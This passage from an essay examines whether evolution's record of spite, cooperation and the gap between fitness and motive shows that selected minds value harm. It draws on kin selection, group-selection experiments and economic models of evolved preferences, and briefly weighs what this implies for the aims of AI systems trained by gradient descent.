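Spite can also spread in larger populations if attackers can pick out victims who are less related to them than other competitors. The usual example is *Copidosoma*, a genus of parasitoid wasps that lay their eggs in moth eggs. As the caterpillar grows, a single wasp egg divides into many genetically identical embryos. Most become ordinary larvae, which eat the caterpillar and turn into adult wasps. Some become sterile soldiers with large jaws, which attack rival larvae and die inside the caterpillar. When a caterpillar contains a female brood and a male brood from the same mother, female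 soldiers kill many of their brothers and spare their identical sisters.

A soldier gains no offspring by killing, but the food its victims would have eaten goes to sisters that carry all of its genes. Some biologists describe the killing as spite towards the brothers, and others as help for the sisters. Under either description, the killing spreads because it benefits the killer's relatives.

So selection usually favours gain to the actor (or its kin) regardless of the harm to others, and favours harm as such only under narrow conditions. This doesn't establish the strong conclusion that evolved minds will want to do harm. A defender of that conclusion could argue that because harm is often a reliable means to gain, an animal might come to want to do harm for its own sake, which is possible but doesn't follow from Hamilton's rule.

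### Restraint without kindness

Animals of the same species often settle disputes by roaring, displaying or sizing each other up, and the loser leaves unhurt. A simple model called the hawk–dove game shows that this restraint need not come from consideration for the rival.

Two animals want the same piece of food, worth 4 units of fitness. A "hawk" always fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its fitness by 10 units. A "dove" displays but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and is injured the other half, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. When two doves meet, each gets the food half the time.

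| | Payoff against a hawk | Payoff against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A lone hawk in a population of doves gets 4 while the doves get 2, so hawks spread when they are rare. Doves also spread when they are rare, because a lone dove in a population of hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −3. Hawks and doves both average 1.2 when 40% of the population are hawks. In general, the share of hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury. All of them would do better in a population of only doves, where the average is 2, but hawks would invade it.

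A third type fights if it reached the food first and retreats if it came second. When two of these meet, one always gives way, so nobody is injured and each averages 2. A hawk among them gets −3 when it runs into an owner and 4 when it runs into a latecomer, which averages 0.5. A dove among them averages 1. Both average less than 2, so neither can spread, which makes the ownership rule an evolutionarily stable strategy. Sinervo defines this as a strategy that no mutant strategy can invade, and credits the idea to John Maynard Smith and George Price.

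No payoff in the table includes any concern for the opponent, even though a population like this appears to respect property. The peace depends entirely on the harm from injury outweighing the value of the food. If the food were worth 12 instead of 4, two fighting hawks would average +1, which beats a dove's 0, and doves would disappear. This restraint also doesn't protect an animal too weak to injure anyone, such as a bear cub, even when adult males avoid fighting each other.

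### How helping spreads

Natural selection can favour helping under several known conditions. The most familiar is kinship, and its most extreme products are the sterile workers of ants, bees and wasps. In these insects, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a father passes all his genes to every daughter. As Sinervo explains, full sisters therefore have a relatedness of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in most animals, and Hamilton argued that this predisposed the group to evolve workers that raise sisters instead of their own young.

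This explanation is incomplete. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, so if a colony raises equal numbers of each sex, her average relatedness to her siblings is 0.5. Termites also have sterile workers, though their sex determination is ordinary. But Hamilton's rule doesn't require a relatedness of 0.75. A worker can gain by helping at 0.5 if she is much better at raising siblings in a large, defended nest than she would be at raising offspring alone.

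Helping can also spread between animals that are not related, provided they meet again. Say that in each round two animals can help each other, which costs each helper 1 and gives the other 3, and that after each round there is a probability *w* of another. Two animals that help as long as the other does gain 2 per round, or 2/(1 − *w*) in total. One that cheats such a partner gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cheating therefore pays less when

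2 / (1 − *w*) > 3, or *w* > 1/3.

Selection can favour reciprocal help when *wb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost of helping, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *w* is the chance that the two will meet again. This is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness. But a single reciprocator in a population of cheats helps each new partner once and gets nothing back, so reciprocators need some way of finding each other before they can spread, such as living near relatives.

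If animals can choose their partners, a cheat may lose out even if no other animal tracks its behaviour over many encounters. Small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer to eat the clients' skin mucus. A bitten client can switch to another cleaner, so a cleaner that bites too often loses clients, unless they have no other cleaner to visit.

The remaining condition is that something stops members of a group from gaining at each other's expense. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which would become males. Because the queen mates with many males, most workers are half-sisters, so a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (0.25) than to a half-sister's sons (0.125). Workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. This would count as infanticide, yet it helps to keep the colony together because a worker gains little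 by laying eggs that are likely to be eaten.

### The predators that were supposed to hold back

Some biologists once hoped to find much broader cooperation in nature. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals had evolved to sacrifice their own reproduction so that their group would not outgrow what its environment could support (Tooby, 2023, *On the False Allure of Group Selection*). Predators, on this view, would have fewer young than they could, and so avoid eating all their prey. Groups that held back would survive while others starved. Biologists call this process **group selection** because it works through differences in the success of groups.

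The evolutionary biologist George Williams and others replied that such a group is vulnerable to cheats. If most foxes limit their litters and one does not, its many cubs eat the rabbits that the others spared, and its descendants take over. Group selection could prevent this only if groups died out or multiplied fast enough to outpace the change within them. Lecture slides from the University of Utah give two reasons to doubt that this happens often. Migration makes groups more alike without making individuals more alike, and a group often lasts for many generations, while individuals are replaced in each one. According to the slides, detailed models support this conclusion, and most biologists doubt that group selection is important in nature.

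Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses this episode as a cautionary tale in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. He says that restraint could in principle evolve if the cost to those who hold back, divided by the benefit to their neighbours, were less than the average relatedness between neighbours. This is Hamilton's rule applied to neighbours instead of family. But the cost or the groups must be very small. He cites a simulation in which restraint cost 3% of fitness, groups made up entirely of altruists were twice as fit as selfish groups, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20% of those that died. Altruists and selfish individuals coexisted, but doubling either the group size or the cost let selfishness take over completely.

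Animals sometimes have fewer young than they could. Yudkowsky's example is a bird that lays four big eggs instead of eight small ones because more of her chicks survive that way. The smaller clutch doesn't stop her descendants from overrunning the food supply.

### Wade's beetles

The biologist Michael Wade tested group selection in the laboratory by selecting among populations of red flour beetles every 37 days (*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, 1976). In one treatment, the populations with the most adults founded the next generation of populations, and in another, the ones with the fewest did. Wade also kept a series without selection between populations to see what selection between individuals did by itself.

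The low-number treatment is the relevant one for the foxes because it favoured low numbers, which breeding restraint would also produce. Yudkowsky writes of the beetles that "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restraining their breeding. He thinks this is obvious in retrospect, and that biologists missed it because they wanted nature to be harmonious.

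The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked up Wade's paper and could not find the result. In a footnote to his essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*, he reports that in Wade's chart the adults selected for low numbers ate eggs and larvae at *lower* rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as the beetles selected for high numbers. He saw nothing about female larvae in particular. He allows that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind.

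Carlsmith is right about the averages, but the text of Wade's paper explains that they hide differences between the low-number populations. Some had more cannibalism than the controls. Others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade's explanation was that there are many ways for a population to stay small. So cannibalism did increase in some populations, as Yudkowsky says, but it was one response among several, and nothing in the paper seems to support the detail about females. (A later experiment of Wade's, from 1980, also looked at cannibalism rates, so it is a candidate for the missing source.)

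The populations that laid fewer eggs do not fit well with Yudkowsky's version of the story. A beetle cannot decide to have fewer offspring for the good of the group, but laying fewer eggs is about as close as it can get to the restraint that he says did not appear. Cannibalism was already an ordinary part of life in this species, and it helps to regulate the beetles' numbers. Flinn and Campbell found that over four days larvae ate 12 eggs, adult females 7 and adult males 2.

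Part of his lesson still holds despite the correction. Selecting for a result does not determine how the animals will bring it about, so it is a guess to assume that the means will be either pleasant or horrible. Wade selected populations for low numbers and got cannibalism in some, slow development in others and low fertility in still others.

An experiment on hens shows the same effect more dramatically. The biologist David Sloan Wilson describes it in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. The animal breeder William Muir wanted hens that would lay more eggs when kept several to a cage, as they are on poultry farms. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell. Those hens had laid more partly by attacking their cage-mates, and after six generations their descendants were plucking and killing each other. When he bred from all the hens in the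 best cages, production rose by 160% in six generations, and the hens were peaceful.

Both methods select for egg production, but they differ in whether a hen can improve her chance of being chosen to breed by making her neighbours lay less. The hens in each cage were sisters, which some of Wilson's colleagues took as proof that this was kin selection under another name. Wilson replies that they were sisters under both methods, so kinship alone cannot explain the difference. He is right, but keeping sisters together also makes the cages differ more from each other, as he says, and so gives selection between cages more variation to act on.

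The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that what Hamilton called relatedness is the share of a trait's variation that lies between groups. Family ties are only one way to raise that share. If everyone in a group is alike and the groups differ, the benefits of helping go mostly to other helpers, which did not happen in the fox model.

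Goodnight also lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection. All found a response, usually a larger one than classical models predict. One reason may be that those models assume each gene has a fixed effect that adds to the others. Goodnight tested this by selecting among small communities of two flour beetle species for traits such as the number of beetles of one species. The communities responded, but the differences between the selected lines vanished when he separated the species. The differences in population size did not return even when he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other. Selection had acted on how the two particular strains affected each other, which selecting the best individuals of one species would have missed.

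We can't tell from laboratory results how often group selection is powerful in the wild. The experimenter decides how often groups reproduce, how many migrants they receive and which groups to discard, whereas nobody controls these things in a fox population. Wilson thinks the experimental groups form much as natural ones might. Even so, the experiments mainly show that group selection can be powerful under the right conditions, which most of its critics had not denied.

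### When groups become individuals

In the comments under *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky clarifies that he doubts group selection can build complex adaptations that require real sacrifice from individuals, unless there is enforcement such as reciprocity, a boundary around the group such as a cell wall, or a guarantee that the members are genetically identical, like the cells of a body. These exceptions are large, since they include the body of every animal.

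Biologists call it a **major transition** when units that had reproduced separately begin to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Separate genes became linked in chromosomes. A bacterium that lived inside another cell became the mitochondrion, which now supplies most of the energy in animal cells. Single-celled organisms evolved into multicellular ones, and solitary insects evolved into species that live in colonies with a queen and sterile workers.

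Hamilton's rule shows why the cells of a body cooperate so closely. An animal usually starts as a single fertilised egg, so the relatedness between its cells is 1, and help can spread if it adds more to another cell's reproduction than it takes from the helper's. A skin cell that dies without descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms if its death helps the eggs or sperm that carry the same genes. New mutations make some cells genetically different, and a cancer is a line of such cells that multiplies at the expense of the rest. A cancer usually dies with the body, so selection between bodies has favoured defences against it.

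Chromosomes have a similar safeguard. When an animal has two versions of a gene, each normally ends up in half of its sperm or eggs, so neither version can gain by sabotaging the other. Sinervo describes an exception in mice, the *t*-allele. A male with one copy passes it on in 85% to 95% of his sperm, while a male with two copies is sterile. The allele spreads, leaving more and more males without offspring, until sterile males are common enough to offset its advantage. Mice would be better off without the *t*-allele, just as foxes would be better off if they didn't overeat their prey, but here the conflict is inside the animal.

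Transitions like these don't require generosity. David Sloan Wilson, in a 1997 abstract in the University of Maryland's *Group Selection*, treats the evolution of groups into organism-like units and the evolution of altruism as separate themes, and says their relationship is more complex than people often assume. Once a member of a group can reproduce only if the whole group does, it loses little or nothing on balance by helping the group, so help that began as a sacrifice may no longer be one.

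Anyone who infers the character of evolved minds from the harm in nature has to count these cases too. Cooperation on this scale is at least as much a product of selection as infanticide is, and it is far more common, because every animal, including those that kill, is made of cooperating cells. But selection does not produce general goodwill. Ant colonies whose workers never reproduce fight neighbouring colonies to the death, and male chimpanzees cooperate closely on the raids in which they kill. Members of a group help each other to the extent that they share descendants or depend on each other, and outsiders may be worse off because the group is so well organised.

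## The difference between reproductive success and what a creature wants

Hamilton's rule can explain why a male bear kills a cub and why a worker ant raises her sisters, but it contains no term for what either animal wants. According to premise 3, what a process selects for shows in what its products value. This is an inference from why a behaviour spread to the state of mind behind it, but biologists have treated these as separate questions since the 1960s.

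### Why a male mouse stops killing pups

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause. The **proximate cause** of a behaviour is whatever in the animal and its surroundings produces it now. The **ultimate cause** is the evolutionary history that shaped animals to behave this way. Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, divided the field into four questions.

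House mice show how the questions differ. In many laboratory strains, a male that has never mated usually attacks any pups he finds. About three weeks after he mates, he stops attacking pups and often grooms them and keeps them warm. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so the change comes when his own young are due.

| Tinbergen's question | Answer for the male mouse |
|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | The smell of pups, acting on a brain that mating may have changed |
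| Development: how did this mouse come to behave this way? | He attacked pups until he mated, and stopped about three weeks later |
| Function: how does the behaviour affect reproduction? | Killing a rival's pups can let him breed sooner, and stopping in time spares his own |
| Evolutionary history: how did it arise in his ancestors? | In mammals generally, infanticide tends to appear after a species has begun to live in groups |

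Questions about a trait's mechanism and development are proximate, while questions about its function and evolutionary history are ultimate. A correct answer to one may not answer the others.

A male mouse apparently has something in his brain that counts the nights since he mated, and this leads him to spare his own pups without any idea of fatherhood. Frederick vom Saal and his colleagues kept mated males under artificial days of 22 or 27 hours. The males stopped killing pups after about the same number of day-night cycles, not the same number of hours. At the right point in the count, a male will also spare a stranger's pups. From the function alone, we might have guessed that he recognises his own pups and wants to protect them.

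### Carrying out adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that animals in general carry out their adaptations and do not pursue fitness. Yudkowsky popularised the idea in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*.

One reason to expect this is that fitness is a hopeless guide to action. An animal choosing between two berries cannot wait to see which one leads to more grandchildren, but it can taste which is sweeter. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of arguments from evolution to AI, adds that genes could hardly specify an adult's desire for something as abstract as genetic fitness, reliably and in every environment. (There are formal models of when selection would favour creatures that want fitness itself, but they don't change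 the fact that wanting it and having it are different things.)

When a cue no longer signals the benefit it used to, the animal still follows the cue. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, and keep feeding it when it is several times her size. She has no view about her fitness, so she isn't mistaken about it. She feeds whatever begs in her nest, and in most nests that is her own chick.

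### Selfish genes and unselfish animals

In Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene", "selfish" describes a gene's effects, not motives. A gene is selfish in his sense if its effects leave more copies of it, and one such effect could be a mother's love for her young. The phrase has nonetheless encouraged people to think that evolution shows all animals to be selfish in their motives.

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson distinguished a behaviour's effects on reproductive success from the motives behind it. **Evolutionary altruism** is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's. **Psychological altruism** is wanting another's good for its own sake. A sterile soldier wasp that dies for her sisters is an evolutionary altruist, even if she has no thoughts or feelings. A mother who wants her child to be well for the child's sake is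 a psychological altruist, but her care isn't evolutionary altruism, because it raises the number of her own surviving offspring. A childless monk who nurses plague victims purely to get into heaven helps others at a cost to his own fitness, but his motive is entirely selfish.

Sober and Wilson also argued that selection probably produced some psychological altruism in parents. If a parent wants her child to be safe, she only has to notice danger in order to help. If she wants only to avoid feeling bad, she has to notice the danger, feel bad about it, and believe that helping is the best way to feel better. If each step works 95% of the time, the first parent helps in 95% of emergencies and the second in about 86%. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that a selfish parent could do just as well if no evidence could shift her belief that helping her child was best for herself. This is possible,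 so the argument doesn't prove that parental love is unselfish, but it does show that selection on reproduction gives no reason to assume that it is selfish.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument about friendship in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. Human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes could more simply make an animal look like a good friend by making it one. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect selection to produce real friendship often, and note that lions routinely kill one another's cubs.

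### People who could have more children and don't

Humans are the best test of how far wants can depart from fitness, because we are the only animals that know what fitness is and could pursue it deliberately, yet hardly anybody does. People who could afford to raise ten children often have two and spend the money on other things, such as a bigger house.

Food is the simplest example. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily, until technology gave them Oreos and Doritos. A diet cola sweetened with sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness while supplying almost no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose as a model of how an AI's inner preferences might differ greatly from what its trainers intended. Contraception similarly lets people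 satisfy a desire for sex without reproducing.

The usual measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world rate was about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that more than half of all countries were below 2.1. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 1.5 in 2022. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. At that rate, 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren between them.

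In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations by giving each child a better start. They used records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, and so did their own children. But people who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

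Sperm banks are a cleaner test, because a donor doesn't have to raise the children. A man who wanted as many genetic children as possible would pay to donate. In *A lot of people want kids*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the banks have to pay donors, while people compete hard for promotions and places at Ivy League universities. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children either.

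They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, prevents every disease and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They think most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about children and not about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that this confuses genes as units of inheritance with genes as molecules. An animal could easily carry extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not increase its fitness. If treated children inherited their parents' traits and passed them on, the traits would spread as well as before.

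That seems right, and it makes the DNA example weaker than it looks. But it doesn't affect the sperm bank example, since a donor's children inherit his traits in the ordinary way and most men still aren't interested in donating.

### Human numbers as a measure of success

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks evolution succeeded in aligning humans with reproductive success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that if we score evolution by how many copies of a species' genes exist, humans outscore a typical great ape by a factor of more than 10,000. Whether a particular couple uses condoms doesn't affect this score. He adds that if intelligence regularly turned animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that died out, and we don't.

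Readers of Cannell's essay made the best reply, which is that natural selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whatever happens to the total population. Among foxes that limited their breeding, genes for large litters would spread, even though all the foxes would end up with less food. Selection within a species therefore doesn't promote a large population, though one may come about anyway. Cannell answered that groups ruined by such genes lose out to other groups. This is true, but selection between groups is powerful only under special conditions.

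Cannell's point about missing ruins is also weak evidence. As far as we know, humans are the only species that has ever developed advanced technology. He concedes that we wouldn't be here to look for ruins if our own ancestors had died out this way.

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including memorable ideas and rocks at the bottom of mountains. If humanity spreads to other galaxies, it would be doing extremely well at existing, even though the urges that got it there evolved for life 200,000 years ago.

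One reader complained that this was group selection under another name. Another pointed out that survival helps with almost any goal, as it does for the coffee robot. So even if humans fill the galaxy, that won't show they value existence for its own sake.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. According to the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, nobody can directly measure how closely a brain's aims match fitness, because those aims are complicated and differ from person to person. But even if Cannell and Grace are right, that doesn't support premise 3, because they measure what happened to the species and the premise is about what its members value. There are eight billion people largely because people liked sex, loved their children and didn't want them to die of smallpox, none of which required valuing the size of the population.

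### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, thinks it is misleading to say that humans were supposed to pursue fitness and then stopped. He argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection acts on particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

He illustrates this with an imaginary moth breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder finds all the first kind, three quarters of the second and half of the third pale enough to breed from. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. The pale variant's fitness is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark one's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The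 breeder was selecting for pale wings, and it would be odd to say she was selecting for fitness. Birds that eat the dark moths could produce the same numbers.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of this. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all four, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

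The best objection is that a colour spreads in the wild *because* it helps moths survive and reproduce, whereas a breeder can pick a colour at random and arrange for moths of that colour to breed. When soot blackened English trees, dark peppered moths became common, and when the air cleared, pale ones became common again. The favoured colour changed twice, but its connection to survival and reproduction stayed the same. If selection has a target, it is reasonable to call that connection the target, but it doesn't follow that we should expect a moth or a person to want it.

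Sotala also disputes the claim that contraception broke a link between sex and children, since people could always limit their families by killing or neglecting newborns. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers do, because foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers' children can work. In his view, humans evolved a desire for children alongside many other desires, and still weigh these against each other much as they did before contraception. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people had or wanted children.

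A reader replied that the old desires may be intact and still lead to far fewer children than they once did, and that the comparison with AI requires only this. Sotala agreed that desires can persist after their effects have changed, but he rejected the stronger claim that we should expect a creature's behaviour to become unrecognisably different from what it was selected for.

If Sotala is right, premise 3 is stronger in one respect. Selection for caring about offspring produced creatures that care about offspring. By the same reasoning, an animal whose ancestors gained from a taste for fighting may well have that taste, as some mice do. But we have to identify the motive selection favoured before we can say the animal has it. The male mouse's ancestors gained from killing pups, but this required only an aggressive response to a smell, which switches off after a set number of nights. The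 premise also applies to every tender motive that helped an ancestor breed.

### How evolution differs from training a machine

Engineers train most modern AI systems by **gradient descent**. A system contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates what small change to each parameter would have improved the output, then makes those changes. Like natural selection, this process depends on outward performance, whatever motives produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that trained systems, like people, will end up with aims that nobody chose.

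Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the two processes are too different for this inference. Evolution changes only the genes that set up a brain, which then learns for a lifetime and dies. Assuming two updates a second for 20 years, Pope estimates that a brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution. No AI developer divides up training in a similar way.

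For the same reason, Pope denies that modern people are like a trained system released into an unfamiliar world. A woman in Seoul learned what she wants from a modern childhood, not from one on the savannah, so she and her distant ancestor are more like two systems with the same design and different training. Differences in their behavior therefore aren't an example of a trained mind going wrong in a new environment.

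This is a strong objection to using birth rates to predict how far an AI's aims will drift. But a more modest claim doesn't depend on evolution resembling training. If several inner aims would produce the same results, a test of those results cannot show which aim produced them. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* pointed out that evolution is then just one example of what can happen with any such test. The essay accepts that selection by a criterion can produce minds whose goals don't match that criterion. So the critics mostly agree that a gap is possible, but disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether human history is evidence that a large one is likely.

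Some differences between evolution and training make AI look less safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans got real friendship partly because a genome holds so little information. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it could give a model a vast number of friendly ways of talking without making it care about its friends.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* draws the opposite lesson. Developers choose what to reward, as dog breeders do, whereas nobody chose the rewards that shaped our ancestors. Breeders wanted animals that got on with people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. According to the essay, this isn't entirely comforting, because a superintelligent dog might replace us with better owners.

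Both inferences are guesses about which difference matters most. Pope would rather study AI systems themselves. Where such studies exist, they are better evidence, because researchers can experiment on a trained system without deciding how much it resembles an ape.

### Kinder or crueller than fitness requires

The gap between fitness and motive makes it hard to infer an animal's values from the harm it does. Selection can preserve a rough motive, sometimes a kind one, that also affects behavior in cases where it brings no benefit.

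Consider a bird that lays four eggs, with some invented numbers. Cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, and a cuckoo chick destroys the whole brood. A trusting bird never throws out an egg, so she raises four chicks in 95% of nests, an average of 3.8. A suspicious bird throws out any egg that looks odd. She always catches the cuckoo's, but in 30% of ordinary nests she throws out one of her own by mistake. Her average is

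0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 3.7 ≈ 3.72.

Although the trusting bird sometimes spends weeks feeding the chick that killed her young, she reproduces more successfully than a suspicious bird unless cuckoos visit more than about 7% of nests. Below that rate, selection favors a bird that is more generous than a perfectly informed fitness-seeker would be.

Humans go much further. They adopt unrelated children, leave money to strangers and nurse injured hedgehogs, none of which seems likely to help them leave more descendants. The Katmai bear that adopted an abandoned cub may have been following an equally loose rule about caring for small animals that stay close to her.

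The same kind of error can do harm, as when a fox in a henhouse kills far more birds than it can eat. In humans the motive itself may be nasty. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* asserts that verbal abuse and violence can feel good to the person responsible, because the human brain rewards them. If so, a person could go on enjoying them where they bring no advantage, or even where they lead to prison. (The psychologists who criticised Nell would want to know whether the reward comes from the victim's pain or from winning.)

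A creature that is neither cruel nor indifferent can also cause harm. An Ayoreo mother who buries a newborn may do it because she cannot feed another child, so the act doesn't show that she places no value on its life. To judge that, we would need to know what she would do if there were enough food. The same applies to the bear, but we can't ask him.

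## Mathematical models of the preferences that selection produces

We cannot test premise 3 by rerunning evolution, but economists have built mathematical models in which preferences evolve. Agents in these models inherit preferences, act on them, and reproduce at rates that depend on the results. The preferences that evolve depend heavily on the assumptions and include selfishness, spite, generosity and something close to moral principle.

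### Letting preferences evolve

In the hawk–dove game, each animal inherits a strategy, so a hawk fights whether or not it wants to. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a model whose agents inherit wants instead, and choose their own strategies. Güth later named this the **indirect evolutionary approach**, because selection acts on behaviour only by way of preferences. It has four steps:

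1. Choose a game, and decide how much fitness each outcome brings.
2. Give almost everyone the same preferences and a few mutants different ones. These can rank the outcomes in any order, whatever fitness they bring.
3. Pair the agents up, and let each do what it likes best, given what it expects its partner to do.
4. Compare the average fitness of the two types. If the mutants do worse whenever they are rare, the common preferences are evolutionarily stable.

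Step 3 uses only preferences and step 4 uses only fitness, so an agent's preferences need not match its fitness. For example, an agent that ruins itself for revenge gets what it wants but leaves fewer descendants.

The economist Ingela Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through an example in which two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other puts in *y*, the first gets a fitness of

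(10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*².

The harder one person fishes, the less the other catches for the same effort. If both want only their own fitness, each puts in 4 and gets 16.

Now add a mutant who wants his own fitness minus half of the other person's, so that he is pleased when his rival does badly. If his rival can see this, she expects him to fish hard and cuts her own effort to 3.87, while he puts in 4.52. If she can't see it, she puts in the usual 4 and he puts in 4.5. The fitness figures come out as follows:

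| Pair | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary people | 16 | 16 |
| Spiteful mutant and a rival who can see his preferences | 16.02 | 14.98 |
| Spiteful mutant and a rival who can't | 15.75 | 15 |
| Two spiteful people who can see each other's preferences | 14.81 | 14.81 |

Spite spreads when preferences are visible, because a rare spiteful mutant gets slightly more than the usual payoff of 16. It gains this advantage only because its rival sees the spite and backs down, so if preferences are hidden, the mutant gets less than 16 and spite dies out.

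Both results apply far more widely than this lake. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) found that when agents meet at random in a large population and cannot see each other's preferences, selection favours those who want what brings them fitness. Dekel and his colleagues allowed for all possible preferences and varied how often agents could see each other's, as *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) explains.

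Alger states this result only for mutants who behave differently from fitness-maximisers. Someone who fishes at effort 4 because he likes the number 4 does exactly as well as someone who wants descendants, so selection doesn't favour one over the other. The model predicts what agents will do in this game but not why they do it. It therefore doesn't prove premise 3 on its first reading, that minds value the result selection rewards.

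### When others can see what an agent wants

When agents can see each other's preferences, wanting only fitness is unstable in a very wide class of games. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains why. An agent that departs slightly from the best possible effort loses almost no fitness, because fitness changes very little near its maximum. If the departure also makes partners behave better towards the agent, the agent gains more fitness than it loses.

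Whether the winning departure is nasty or kind depends on the game. Replace the −*y*/2 in the lake formula with *ky*, where *k* is between −1 and 1. If *k* is negative, each person's effort makes the other's less productive, as in the lake. If *k* is positive, it makes the other's more productive, as in a team. Let α be the weight an agent gives to its partner's fitness, compared with 1 for its own. The stable weight is

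α = *k* / (2 − *k*).

In the lake, *k* is −1/2 and α is −0.2, which is mild spite. For a team with *k* = 1/2, α is 1/3, so each member cares a third as much about the other's fitness as about its own. A member known to be generous will work hard, which gives the other a reason to work hard too.

The lake model is the best formal support I know of for the strong conclusion, because its agent wants the rival's loss as an end in itself.

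It would accept a larger catch for both of them less readily than an ordinary person would. Biologists don't count this behaviour as spite, since it raises the actor's fitness. But the same formula produces generous agents wherever working together gets better results, so it supports the strong conclusion only for minds that evolved mainly as visible competitors.

Selection can favour revenge in a similar way. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) models agents who retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the damage. They can reproduce more successfully than agents who do not retaliate, presumably because others are less willing to harm them.

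These models leave room for bluffing. If a fisherman only looked spiteful, his rival would still cut her effort to 3.87. He could then choose the effort that suited him best, about 4.03, and get 16.26, more than the 16.02 that real spite earns. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) makes this objection to the earlier models, and lets the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve alongside preferences. Preferences can be visible without mind-reading, though. Alger points out that relatives can watch each other for years, and that biologists have reached similar results with animals that only adjust to each other's last move.

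### When like meets like

Selection can also favour something other than selfishness when preferences are hidden, provided that partners don't meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that it then favours agents whose utility, the quantity they try to make as large as possible, is

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if the partner acted the same way.

The number κ (kappa) is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule to act only on principles that you could want as universal laws. Alger and Weibull call agents of this kind *Homo moralis*.

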